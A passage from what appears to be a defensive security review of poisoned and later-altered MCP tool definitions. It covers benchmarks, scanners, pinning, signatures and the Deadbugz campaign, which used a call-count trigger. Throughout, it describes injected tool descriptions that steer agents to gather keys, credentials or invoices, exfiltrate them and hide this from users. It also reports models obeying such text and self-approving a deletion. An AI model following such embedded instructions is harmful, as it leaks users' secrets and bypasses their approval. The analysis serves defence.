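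Even with every package frozen, a server's behaviour can change if the program downloads instructions or code while it runs. The reviewer can look for such downloads in the code and block them with a sandbox. But if the server needs an outside service to do its job, part of its behaviour again depends on a machine the reviewer cannot inspect.

### What the benchmarks measured

A benchmark can test the agent that reads a poisoned description or the scanner meant to catch it. The best-known figures are for agents. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,312 attacks against 45 real MCP servers with 353 authentic tools, with the help of language models and manual checks. The conference version (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,348 attacks.

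In each case the researchers put the definitions of a server's real tools and one poisoned tool into the model's instructions, then gave the model an ordinary request. The poisoned tool's description contained an instruction, in some cases to read a private key before any file operation and in others to change an argument, such as the recipient of an e-mail. The poisoned tool never ran, and the attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action.

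The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 agents. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. Reasoning made the Qwen models more vulnerable. For Qwen3-32b, turning it on raised the rate from 23.7% to 58.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of capable models to their skill at following instructions. The highest rate of outright refusal was below 3%, so most failed attacks failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the poisoned text or carrying out the instruction incorrectly.

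The benchmark includes the poisoned text from the start, which is a more basic limit for studying adaptive poisoning than the age of its models. Inspect Evals' *MCPTox*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tests, describes the set-up as a harmless query and a tool set that contains one poisoned tool. The benchmark therefore estimates how often a model obeys poisoned text once it arrives, but not how often a server would send it or whether an inspector would see it. If a server sent poisoned text in 1% of sessions and the model obeyed 72.8% of the time, the attack would succeed in about 0.7% of sessions. That rate would be low only because the server rarely sent the text.

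*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the subject because it includes rug pulls, which it defines as a tool that behaves correctly at first and changes later. It evaluates 13 models on 245 cases covering 20 types of attack. Each case pairs a realistic task, such as financial analysis or managing a code repository, with one attack, and an automatic check tests whether the attacker's goal was met.

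The rug pulls succeeded between 28.57% and 57.14% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5, o4-mini, Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B had the lowest rate, while both Claude models, both Gemini models and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest. Every rate is a multiple of one seventh, so the benchmark probably contains only seven rug-pull cases. If so, two succeeded against the models with the lowest rate and four against those with the highest. With seven cases, a measured rate of four in seven is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 90%. The results show that rug pulls can succeed against models from several companies, but they aren't a sound basis for choosing between those models.

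The set-up also cannot represent some kinds of trigger. Zong and colleagues allowed an agent at most 20 rounds of reasoning and action per task, so a run cannot include a change that happens only after a month of use or a hundred calls. They also tried a safety prompt, which included an instruction to stop at unusual patterns of tool use. Across all types of attack, it lowered the average success rate only from 39.88% to 38.65%, a difference that could easily be chance.

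Neither benchmark shows which inspection would have stopped the attack. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where defences belong, finds this gap throughout the field, with benchmarks mainly measuring whether attacks succeed and seldom connecting them with the available defences. TrustShiftProbe is an exception, since it pairs a server that turns malicious after an honest phase with a defence against it.

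### What the scanner scores measured

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a scanning toolkit with a static part and a dynamic part. The static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns that suggest risky abilities, such as writing files or running commands. The dynamic part runs the server in a sandbox, sends it hostile inputs and records which files, commands and network connections it uses.

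On 491 samples from MCPTox, the static part flagged 367, or 74.7%. The other 124 had no explicit indicators in the dataset's metadata. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate "when capability indicators are present", but this is close to circular, because the scanner searches for those indicators.

The scanner's warnings were also weak, rating 92.3% of the samples as low risk and the rest as medium. Huang and colleagues suggest, among other uses, an automatic gate that blocks new code when the risk is critical, but every poisoned sample would have passed it.

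They also ran both parts on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static part flagged both Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it does not yet support. The dynamic part flagged all nine. This is good evidence that a sandbox can work where a static scanner does not support the language, but weak evidence that the sandbox detected the particular flaws. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their problems ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. The score may therefore reflect what such programs do whenever they run. The paper reports no test on harmless servers, which could settle this. It also reports no server that changed after a delay, so the results do not show that the sandbox would run long enough to reach a trigger.

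In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, Alfred and Bob (2026) tested their scanner, built for the firm Workloft. It caught all 20 poisoned tools they had planted and raised no alarm on 42 tools from the firm's live servers. It also caught a simulated rug pull, because it runs every day and compares each tool with an earlier copy. They acknowledge that an attack in plain language, without a web address or an obvious mention of secrets, could escape detection.

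A scanner's score on fixed samples measures how well it judges harmful text it is shown. An adaptive server withholds that text during inspection, so even a perfect scanner would correctly pass the clean text it receives. The chance of catching such a server is the chance that the harmful text appears during inspection, multiplied by the chance that the scanner recognises it.

Suppose a scanner has a 74.7% chance of recognising the harmful text from the server that misbehaves at random in 1% of sessions. Checking the tool list once catches the server about 0.7% of the time. Checking it in 20 sessions raises this to about 14%. A perfect scanner would add only four percentage points, because 82% of the time the server behaves normally in all 20 sessions. With 299 sessions, the original scanner catches the server about 71% of the time. If the server recognises the inspector every time, neither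 scanner will catch it, however many sessions are checked.

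## Comparing tool definitions with an approved copy

With pinning, the client keeps the tool definition its user approved and compares every later one with it. This can catch a changed definition even if the text was harmless at every earlier inspection. The client does not have to recognise an attack or identify its trigger, such as a call count, a date or a command from the server's operator. A changed definition has to reach the client before it can influence the model, so the client can check it first.

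### How pinning works

Tool definitions are sent as JSON, a text format in which the order of an object's fields and the spaces between them do not affect its meaning. A server could send the same tool definition with the name before the description one day and after it the next. To avoid false alarms, the client rewrites each definition in a canonical form, with fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, before comparing definitions. Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a format for signing tool definitions, uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard, for this step.

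The client then computes a fingerprint with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. If C(*d*) is the canonical form of a definition *d*, its fingerprint under the common hash function SHA-256 is:

F(*d*) = SHA-256(C(*d*))

The same definition always gives the same fingerprint. Two different definitions could share one by accident, but the chance is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has found a practical way to construct such a pair.

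The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fetch the server's complete tool list.
2. Put each definition into canonical form and compute its fingerprint.
3. Show the user the definitions, and store the text and fingerprint of each one the user approves.
4. At every later refresh, compute the fingerprints again before the model reads the list.
5. Pass on the tools whose fingerprints match.
6. Withhold any tool that is new or has changed, show the user the old and new text, and replace the stored copy only if the user approves.

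The client should label each approved copy with the server's address or start command rather than its name, because two servers may use the same name under the Model Context Protocol.

For the text formatter, the canonical form that the user approves on Monday might be:

```json
{"description":"Tidies headings and spacing. Send only the selected text.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"text":{"type":"string"}},"required":["text"],"type":"object"},"name":"format_text"}
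```

On Friday the server returns the same definition with a different second sentence:

```json
{"description":"Tidies headings and spacing. Send the whole document.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"text":{"type":"string"}},"required":["text"],"type":"object"},"name":"format_text"}
```

The two fingerprints differ, so the client withholds the tool. With SHA-256, even a one-letter edit changes about half of the fingerprint's 256 bits, so the fingerprint shows that something changed but not what. The client therefore needs the stored text to show the user that "Send only the selected text" has become "Send the whole document". The change may be legitimate, since a formatter might need the whole document to number its headings, or it may be a way to collect more text. Pinning cannot distinguish these cases, so the user has to decide.

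MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* documents a working version of this check in a proxy between clients and servers. The proxy marks each tool as approved, pending or changed. It blocks calls to pending and changed tools and also keeps them out of its index. Blocking calls alone would not have stopped Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, because the model never had to call the malicious tool, only read its description.

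The timing of the fingerprint update also matters. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a similar program, requires the program to issue a critical alert when a fingerprint differs and to "update the stored fingerprint version". The wording leaves open whether the new fingerprint replaces the old one immediately. If it does, and nobody acts on the alert, the next check will compare the changed definition with its own fingerprint and find no difference.

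### What the fingerprint has to cover

An attacker can use a tool's input schema as well as its description. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, the attack sent stolen files out through a free-text note argument on an addition tool. A tool approved without such an argument could gain one later while its main description stayed the same. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server can also mark an argument so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, which network equipment along the way can read. The protocol's guidelines discourage marking passwords or personal data this way, but if a developer did so, a fingerprint of the description would not change.

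Annotations matter because some hosts use them to decide whether to ask the user before running a tool. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source hosts and agent-building kits to trace what happens before a tool call. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses a tool's annotations to decide whether to prompt the user, and Visual Studio Code skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. If a server changes the label on a file-deleting tool to read-only, users of these products may stop seeing prompts for it.

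The client needs to check the tool's name because it uses the name to find the stored copy. A renamed tool should count as new and need approval. Microsoft's draft also requires an alert if a tool's name is within two single-character edits of a tool name on another server, since the model or the user could confuse the two.

Besides tools, servers can offer prompts, which are ready-made templates that guide the model. The protocol delivers prompts in a separate list with its own change notice, so a client that pins only the tool list will miss a changed prompt. A fingerprint of the definition also doesn't cover content stored elsewhere. For example, an icon can be a web address, and the picture there can change while the address stays the same.

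Existing tools cover only some of these fields. MCPProxy hashes the name, description and input schema, and the PyPI page for *mcpseal* describes a command-line program that does the same. Microsoft's draft hashes the description and the schema. None of the three lists annotations, display titles or output schemas among the hashed fields.

A personal project listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, tested changes to tool definitions that a fingerprint of the description alone would miss. According to the project, definitions under the July 2026 revision contain fields that an approval dialog does not show. In 120 calls with models from two companies, most of the changes did not affect either model's behaviour. But one change tried to extract data, and GPT-5.6 Terra carried it out in all six trials, while Claude Opus 5 refused in all six. Six successes in six trials are compatible with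 a true rate as low as 54%, but the difference between the models is too large to be explained by chance. The project is small, and its results suggest that the fields outside the dialog mostly mislead the person who approves the tool and occasionally have a serious effect on the model.

### Where the comparison takes place

Invariant Labs released an early pinning tool, MCP-Scan, in April 2025. It reads the client's configuration, connects to the servers listed there and checks their tool descriptions for suspicious text. It also stores a hash of each tool and reports any change the next time it runs. A user who runs such a scanner once a week can therefore use a changed tool for days before learning of the change.

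A separate scanner also opens its own connection, so a server that recognises the scanner can keep sending it the approved list while sending the user's client a different one.

Trail of Bits closed this gap in July 2025 with mcp-context-protector, a wrapper that the client starts in place of the server. All traffic passes through the wrapper, so it checks the list the client is about to receive. It applies the "trust on first use" rule that the firm had recommended in April and blocks the server's tools until the user approves the server's configuration in a separate command-line program.

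Keeping that approval out of the model's control is a sensible precaution. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, a server would delete a note only if a confirmation argument was set, and text in a tool result told the model to delete a note the user wanted to keep. The injected text did not mention the argument, but the models could set it themselves, and in 127 of 169 attempts they did so and deleted the note. A renewed approval that a model can supply therefore does not protect against a description that manipulates the model.

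The mcpseal program also sits between the client and its servers. It first launches each configured server and records the fingerprints in a lock file, which a team can keep in its shared repository. It then rewrites the client's configuration so that the servers start through its proxy. If a server first showed the program a clean list and later sent the client a different one, the proxy would detect the mismatch. This works only if the proxy passes on the same copy it compared, because the server could send something different if the proxy requested a second copy for the client.

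A comparison at start-up would have caught Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day server, which changed between its first and second launch, but it would miss a server that changes after several calls in a long session. *Tool Definition Pinning*, the documentation for an adapter that sits between clients and servers, gives mid-session changes as the reason for the pinning feature.

The same documentation recommends a separate control for the first list of tool definitions, because pinning protects whatever the user approved. Trail of Bits' example, a tool description triggered by a certain phrase, was harmful from the start, so once a user had approved it, every later comparison would have passed. The first list therefore needs a scan or a careful reading before the user approves it.

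### What a signature adds

Pinning shows that a definition has changed but not who wrote it. In June 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed in *ETDI* using digital signatures to identify the publisher. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives clients the public one, perhaps through a registry. The publisher signs the whole definition, including its schemas, version number and required permissions, with the private key, and the client checks the signature with the public key.

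A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact text, so a client can detect a change made by an intruder who doesn't have the key. The client can also detect an impostor if it knows whose key to expect. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed his package with his own key, and only a client that required Postmark's key would have rejected it.

A valid signature does not show that a definition is harmless, because a dishonest publisher, or someone who has stolen an honest publisher's key, can sign a harmful one. ETDI relies on renewed consent to protect against both. Every change to a definition needs a new signed version, and the client asks the user before accepting it. The client also compares fingerprints when the version number has stayed the same, so a publisher cannot avoid the question by reusing the old number. This part of ETDI is ordinary pinning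 and would work without signatures.

If a server presents a version older than the approved one, the paper's pseudo-code logs a warning and leaves it to local policy whether to allow, warn or block. It then stores the older version as the approved copy. A client that followed the code literally and had no such policy could replace a corrected definition with a flawed one without asking anyone.

ETDI would also miss the attack that Bhatt and colleagues use to explain rug pulls. In their example, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool, and weeks later its publisher changes the server's code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads them. The tool's name and version stay the same, and its definition doesn't have to change, so the old signature and fingerprint would still be valid.

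To expose such hidden changes, the paper proposes including a hash of the tool's API contract in the definition. The contract formally describes the requests the tool's backend accepts and the responses it returns, so changing it would force a new version. But the wallpaper tool could upload documents without changing its contract, and the publisher supplies the hash in any case. The client could also restrict the tool to its declared permissions. That can protect data behind an online service that checks permissions, but not files that a local program can open directly. Comparing definitions also can't detect a server that puts harmful text only in its results.

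Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI can be built, but they report no measurements of its speed or of how users respond to the repeated requests. They also acknowledge that it needs wide adoption, since a client can check signatures only if publishers provide them.

### Microsoft's invoice scenario

By June 2026, large companies were connecting agents to their finance systems, and how to handle renewed approval had become a question of company procedure. Microsoft illustrated this question with an invoice scenario in security guidance that DZone dates to 30 June 2026.

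In the scenario, a finance team builds an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. The agent can use the company's list of approved suppliers, its e-mail, and an outside server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the outside server, but nobody reviews its security separately. A developer later updates the server. The tool's name and the summary users see stay the same, but the description the model reads now contains an instruction to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each bank-details check, supposedly to help detect fraud.

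If the company's configuration does not require a new approval, the changed description takes effect immediately. Microsoft calls this "silent re-trust". When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices and sends the summary to the server, which returns a plausible confirmation while passing the data to the attacker. Every step is within the agent's normal permissions, so there may be no alert.

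Pinning could stop the attack when the new description arrives, but only if the fingerprint covers the text the model reads and the approval page shows that text. A page that showed only the tool's name and summary would look unchanged. Microsoft recommends that companies treat tool descriptions like system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and review every change to them for important agents.

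Besides this review, the guidance recommends turning off the setting that allows all of a server's tools, inspecting the data in outgoing calls and requiring human approval for actions such as access to financial data. Inspecting outgoing calls could catch the invoice summary even if the description had been harmful from the start. Microsoft recommends only its own products and gives no detection rates for them. It states that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it names no victim, so the scenario is better evidence of how an attack could work than of how often one happens.

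Microsoft classifies the attack as both tool misuse and a weakness in the agent's supply chain, two categories in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks published by the security non-profit OWASP in December 2025. OWASP's supply-chain advice includes pinning tools and prompts by a hash of their content and checking them again at run time. These checks would catch the changed description in the invoice scenario. The remedy for tool misuse is to limit what the agent may send, which is still necessary when a harmful description has passed every comparison.

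### The protocol revision of 28 July 2026

Four weeks after Microsoft's guidance, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol released a revision that makes some comparisons more informative but does not require any. According to their summary of the changes, tool lists no longer vary between connections. The detailed rules also forbid a server to change the list as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A server that sends a new description because the client has made a certain number of calls breaks this rule, whatever the description contains.

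A malicious server can ignore the rule. The revision also lets lists change over time and vary with the caller's permissions, so a single difference can be innocent. But defenders can still use the rule as a test, because two connections with the same account should receive the same list at the same moment. They need to repeat the test because any request may go to any copy of a server, according to the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), and an operator may be part-way through updating those copies. If the lists still differ, the defender has grounds to reject the server without judging the text of the tool definitions.

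The new caching rules could help a company that inspects tools centrally. A server can mark its list as "public", which allows a shared gateway to store one copy and serve it to any user. The company could inspect that copy and give it to every employee, so the server could not send the inspector and the employees different lists. Many lists will not be marked public, however, because the official Python software development kit marks lists as private and immediately out of date unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. For private lists, the gateway can still compare each employee's copy with the approved one.

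Caching does not weaken pinning, because a changed definition on the server cannot reach the model while the client uses its stored list. The client needs to compare only when it fetches a new list. Long lists arrive in pages, and the Model Context Protocol does not guarantee that all pages come from the same version of the list. It recommends that clients that need a consistent copy fetch again from the beginning. A client that skips this could treat a tool as removed when it has only moved to another page.

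Change notices cannot replace comparing tool definitions with the approved copy, because a malicious server can choose not to send notices. The Model Context Protocol even lets a server respond to a subscription request by agreeing to send only some of the requested kinds of notice.

The revision does not require users to approve a changed definition, and its tools page does not recommend this either. The list of changes also omits SEP-1766, a proposal for servers to publish a fingerprint for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design document for a gateway, recorded that the proposal was still open on 1 May 2026. Even if the maintainers adopt it, clients will have to compute the fingerprints themselves, because a dishonest server could send the old fingerprint with a new definition.

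### Which clients warn of a change

There is little evidence on how many clients warn their users. Elastic Security Labs found in 2025 that most clients did not ask for approval again. *MCP Rug Pull Attacks*, an article by the security vendor SecureW2, also claims that most clients keep no copy of the definitions to compare with, but gives no source. Cursor's July 2025 fix covers entries in its configuration file, and Zed's automatic reload brings in changed tools, but neither feature warns users about a changed description.

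A client can fully follow the new MCP revision without warning users that a tool definition has changed. Codex CLI gained optional support for the revision on 7 August 2026, according to *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026), but that doesn't show whether it warns users. Users can test a client by connecting it to a harmless server they control, changing one sentence of a tool description, and checking whether the client asks for approval.

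Prompts before individual calls are better documented. Yao and colleagues found that 32 of the 41 open-source products had no approval step for ordinary calls by default, including 16 of 25 finished applications and all 16 software kits. Only seven prompted before ordinary calls, among them Visual Studio Code and Zed. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, to the 25 open-source ones lowered the share of destructive tool calls without approval from 60.7% to 47.5%, about what would happen if all seven blocked or asked about every such call. For the closed-source applications, Yao and colleagues relied on documentation instead of code.

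The study assumes honest servers and does not examine changed definitions, but its results show that when a client gives no warning, the action that a changed description causes can run without anyone's approval in most of the open-source products.

A warning about a change is useful only if people read it. Shen and colleagues describe a note-taking server that asks for approval 50 times a day until its users accept every request automatically. They suggest that clients watch for approvals given too quickly. Legitimate updates can have the same effect if every corrected spelling mistake produces a warning. Showing only the changed sentence, as in the formatter example, makes each decision quicker but does not reduce the number of decisions.

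Li and Feng (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, note that tired users turn to lasting permissions such as "Always Allow", which then silently cover riskier uses of the same tool. A client could limit the damage by ending the permission when the tool's definition no longer matches the approved fingerprint. Li and Feng instead built software that offers narrower permissions. In their study of 16 people, participants chose these 3.5 times as often as permission for a whole tool, and 15 preferred the new system. These results show that people will accept narrower permissions, but not that they would notice a harmful sentence in a changed description.

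## August 2026: the Deadbugz campaign

On the evening of 10 August 2026, someone using a single GitHub account proposed adding the same malicious MCP server to a series of unrelated software projects. The server offered two harmless tools, then changed their definitions to include harmful text once a client had made three tool calls. Fogel (2026) disclosed the campaign two days later in *Deadbugz*, written for the security company Pillar Security. The npm packages of 2025, such as `postmark-mcp`, had turned harmful when their publishers released new versions. This server needed no new release because its code already contained the harmful text.

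### Twenty-three pull requests

The proposals were pull requests, which are suggested changes to a project's files that its maintainers can merge or reject. Fogel counted 23 of them in 74 minutes, sent to projects for AI, MCP and developer tools. The account also created 21 repositories that day, which is consistent with the usual practice of preparing a pull request in a personal copy of the project.

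Seventeen of the requests added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration. If a maintainer had merged one, editors that read such files could have offered the server to anyone who opened the project. Cursor, for instance, asks for approval when it finds a new entry, but the user would have been approving a server with a plausible name and, at that moment, two clean tool definitions.

Another four requests contained an entry that would run a Python script from a hidden folder in the user's home directory. A project's repository does not normally put files there, and Fogel does not explain how the script would have reached the machine. Without the script, the entry would have failed to start. The last two requests proposed adding the server to a directory or listing, where users might have found it themselves.

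When Pillar reviewed the requests, 19 were closed and four were still open. None had been merged through GitHub. A maintainer can also copy a change into a project by hand and close the request, so these figures do not completely rule out that a project adopted the server, but Fogel reports no such case.

Maintainers could have refused the change without knowing about the trigger. A stranger had asked them to connect their contributors' AI agents to an unknown outside service that the projects did not need, and the hidden script was even more suspicious. Refusing such changes takes little effort, but it protects only projects whose maintainers read changes to configuration files as carefully as changes to code.

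Other attackers had already used such files to much greater effect. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 software packages. The malware exploited configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, among other parts of the development process. It ran malicious code directly, whereas the 17 remote entries in Deadbugz relied on a model to read and follow a changed description.

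### What changed after the third call

The server had two working tools, one that formatted text and one that summarised it. It counted each client's `tools/call` requests in memory. Once a client's count reached three, the server changed its answers to that client's requests for the tool list and for prompt templates.

The tools kept their harmless names, but the new text told the agent to look for login keys, credentials for Amazon's cloud service, the history of commands typed on the machine, and configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. It also told the agent to hide the search from the user.

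Pillar triggered the change with three requests to tidy a line of harmless filler text. Neither the date nor the content of the calls mattered. The low threshold suited the attacker because an ordinary user might reach it within minutes, but it also made the trigger far easier to find than one that activates only after a month or on a particular kind of document.

The third call returned a normal result. In the controlled test that Fogel describes, the harmful instructions appeared only when the researchers then requested a prompt. The attack therefore depended on the client making another request to the server. The server advertised support for the list-changed notice, which can trigger such a request mid-session. A client that fetched definitions only at start-up would have kept the clean ones until its next connection.

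Even then, the client would have received the harmful list only if the server still recognised the client and had not restarted, because a count held in memory is lost when the program stops. A client usually launches a local server afresh for each session, so if the hidden script counted calls in the same way, the client would have had to make three calls and refresh the list within one session to receive the harmful definitions.

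The change also broke the July revision's rule against altering the tool list as a side effect of other requests. If the server claimed to follow that revision, a tester could have rejected it for that alone.

### What each check would have found

The server's code counts each client's tool calls. When a client requests the tool list, the server sends the clean definitions if it has counted fewer than three calls from that client, and the harmful ones if it has counted three or more. An inspector who only queries the server can catch the changed definitions by requesting the list after the third call.

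| Check | Count when the inspector last fetched the list | What the inspector receives | Does it expose the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listing | 0 | Two ordinary definitions | No |
| Two calls and a new listing | 2 | Two normal results and the same definitions | No |
| Three calls without a new listing | 0 | Three normal results | No |
| Three calls and a new listing | 3 | Changed definitions | Yes |
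| Reading the public source | No listing needed | The counter, the threshold and the harmful text | Yes |
| Pinning at every refresh | 3 or more, at the first refresh after the third call | Definitions that differ from the approved copy | Yes, if the client checks before the model reads them |

An automated test can easily make the mistake of calling tools three times without fetching the tool list again. A test program that fetches the list, tries each tool twice and examines the results would make four calls to this server. It would pass the threshold and report no problems, even though the server was by then ready to send harmful definitions. Fetching the list again at the end would have exposed the attack.

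The calls also have to count towards the same client. Fogel does not explain how the server identified clients. If it used the connection, a scanner that opened a new one for every call would never have got past a count of one. If it used something more lasting, such as an account, calls from separate sessions would have added up. A tester who does not know which applies should make all the calls through one connection, then request the list again on that connection.

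A regular scan has the same difficulty. The daily scan that Alfred and Bob built for Workloft runs at four in the morning, and their account of it mentions no tool calls. Against Deadbugz, a scanner that made no tool calls would have had a call count of zero every night, however often the firm's agents used the tools. It would have detected the change only if the server counted the scanner and the agents as one client, and even then, possibly hours after an agent had read the new text.

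Pinning in the user's own client avoids this problem because the same client checks the list and makes the calls. Fogel recommends this check and renewed approval, and says clients should also control sensitive actions by policy, whatever a description contains.

The changed prompts are harder to detect. Fingerprinting the list of available prompts might not have helped, because that list contains names and short descriptions, while the harmful text arrived when the client requested a prompt's full content. That content can also vary for legitimate reasons, since a server may insert the user's own words into a template. A client could still store the template's fixed wording and show the user any change to it. The risk is somewhat smaller than with tools, because the user typically chooses a prompt from a menu.

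### Reading the source

The account that sent the pull requests had also published the server's source code. Fogel found the three-call condition and the harmful text there, and confirmed that the running server's behavior matched the code. A reviewer could have found both without connecting to the server.

Reading the Deadbugz server's source before approval would have exposed it, and so would making three harmless calls and then requesting a new tool listing. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026), a security company's monthly digest, is therefore wrong about Deadbugz when it states that a server like this "passes every check you run before approving it". The digest also states that the harmful definitions appear only once the server is "trusted and in use", but the server counted calls and had no way to distinguish a user's from a tester's. Fogel writes more carefully that a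 brief inspection or a limited test may receive only clean definitions.

Adversa AI also says the campaign pushed the server into multiple projects, but none of the 23 pull requests had gone through GitHub's merge function when Pillar reviewed them. Adversa AI's main recommendation, to keep checking tool definitions after approval, is sound. But it advises clients that store definitions to compare them at every reconnection, which may not be often enough, because Deadbugz could complete its change within one connection.

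Reading the source worked here because the attacker had published it. Harmful code in a public repository is reason enough to reject a remote server, but clean code there does not show what the operator runs. If the attacker had left the counter out of the public copy, reading the source would not have revealed it, though making the three calls and requesting a new listing would still have exposed the change.

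Reviewers often cannot independently verify remote code. The security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 and found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Ox Security could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, so reviewers may not know whom to ask about the code.

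Ox Security also reports that 82% of the servers (presumably only those it flagged) were malicious in the first version it observed, and concludes that defenders had no clean version to compare with. This seriously limits the usefulness of comparing releases. It does not settle whether pinning would work, because a server's code can be malicious from its first version while the definitions it sends are still clean, as with Deadbugz.

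### What the disclosure establishes

Pillar established that one account had sent all the pull requests and that the live server returned credential-seeking instructions after three calls. The pull requests and source code were public at the time, so anyone could check them. The evidence for the attack mechanism is therefore strong, even though it comes from a company that sells security products for AI.

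Fogel reports no evidence of harm, such as an identified victim or a stolen credential. He also describes no test in which a model received the changed text and acted on it, so the attack's success rate is unknown. The success rates in MCPTox varied too widely between models to provide an estimate.

The operator may know more about the campaign's reach, because the source code included an option to message the operator when a client connected, made its first call or reached the threshold. Fogel does not report whether anyone had turned this option on, and has published no records of such messages.

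The harmful prompt also contained a Bitcoin address next to the campaign's name. Investigators can search for the address elsewhere to connect related incidents, but as Fogel points out, it doesn't prove that anyone paid or show who was behind the campaign. Anyone can copy an address into a text. The GitHub account and an account on the social network X also link to each other in their profiles, but these links don't identify a person.

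If a company finds the server in its configuration, the client's logs are the best evidence of what happened. Fogel advises saving them before cleaning up, then examining refreshes of the tool definitions and the agent's actions after the third call. A log of calls to this server alone would show only text going in and tidied text coming out, so investigators also need the tool lists and prompts that the client received, and the agent's calls to other tools, which it would have used to read the keys and credentials. Fogel promised updates as Pillar verified more, but on 22 September the disclosure still carried its original date of 12 August.

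### A later campaign without the trigger

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a further campaign in which an MCP server waited for a number of calls before attacking. The closest case also used GitHub, but its servers attacked as soon as they started. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched two malicious programs on Windows. One stole data, and the other was a clipboard hijacker, which typically replaces a copied payment address with the attacker's.

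The security company Apiiro had reported the campaign on 26 November and named it MIOU. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises Apiiro's findings. Users followed instructions to copy a server from GitHub and add it to their agent's configuration. In Apiiro's test, the server installed its dependencies and fetched the malicious payload about 18 seconds after launch. The delay may be only the time the installation took, but a tester who read the server's tool list and closed it within a few seconds could have missed the download.

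The controls that suit Deadbugz would have done little against MIOU. MIOU's servers did not need to change a tool definition, so a client that compared fingerprints of the definitions could have found no changes. A prompt before each tool call would not have helped either, because the malicious programs ran before any call. A reviewer could have looked for the download in the code, and a sandbox could have blocked it.

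MIOU also left evidence of payments, which is missing for Deadbugz. Apiiro traced about $49,900 in payments since February to 23 wallets that the clipboard hijacker used. These payments are better evidence of real losses than an address in a prompt, but they do not show how much came from people who had installed an MCP server.

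## How often honest servers change

Pinning triggers warnings for honest changes as well as hostile ones, so the usefulness of a warning depends on how many warnings come from routine maintenance. Researchers began to measure this in 2026.

### Tool definitions across releases

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct figures in *MCPEvol-Bench*, a benchmark of how well agents cope when their tools change. They collected the release histories of 515 npm servers, covering 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools, and compared each server's initial tools with those in its latest version. Developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed another 22.1%.

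These shares do not give a monthly rate, because one server's history may cover a few weeks and another's more than a year. The sample also leaves out most of the 1,461 packages that the researchers downloaded, because they kept only servers they could get running. A separate part of the study followed 1,869 remote servers for three months, but it measured outages. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth.

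In the npm packages, the most common changes were edited tool descriptions and new tools. An attacker who poisons a tool after approval typically also edits its description, so a reviewer can't reliably tell an attack from an honest update by the kind of change alone.

A change in the agent's behaviour is not clear evidence of an attack either. Liu and colleagues created further versions of the servers by having a language model edit them as a developer would. One edit added a remark to a train-ticket tool that another tool could look up station codes. The remark was accurate and harmless in intent, but the agent then searched for trains between two particular stations instead of between the two cities, and its score for the task fell from perfect to 5 out of 10.

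In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) counted how often pinning would interrupt a user. They ran 604 releases of 39 servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared each release with the next one in the sample. A client that pinned whole definitions would have asked for 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, and in 807 of these only a description or title had changed. It would also have asked about 907 new tools.

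For the official reference servers, the client would have shown 109 prompts about existing tools in 337 comparisons, or about one for every three comparisons. For popular servers from other publishers, it would have shown 1,895 prompts in 228 comparisons, or about eight per comparison. The researchers sampled at most 20 releases per package, so one comparison may span several real updates.

### What changes in the official registry

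Other studies cover far more servers by using the official MCP registry, a public catalogue in which developers list their servers. An entry contains a server description of at most 100 characters, software packages and remote addresses, but no tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found none in 72,606 version records. A developer can therefore rewrite every tool definition without changing the entry, and registry figures don't measure those changes.

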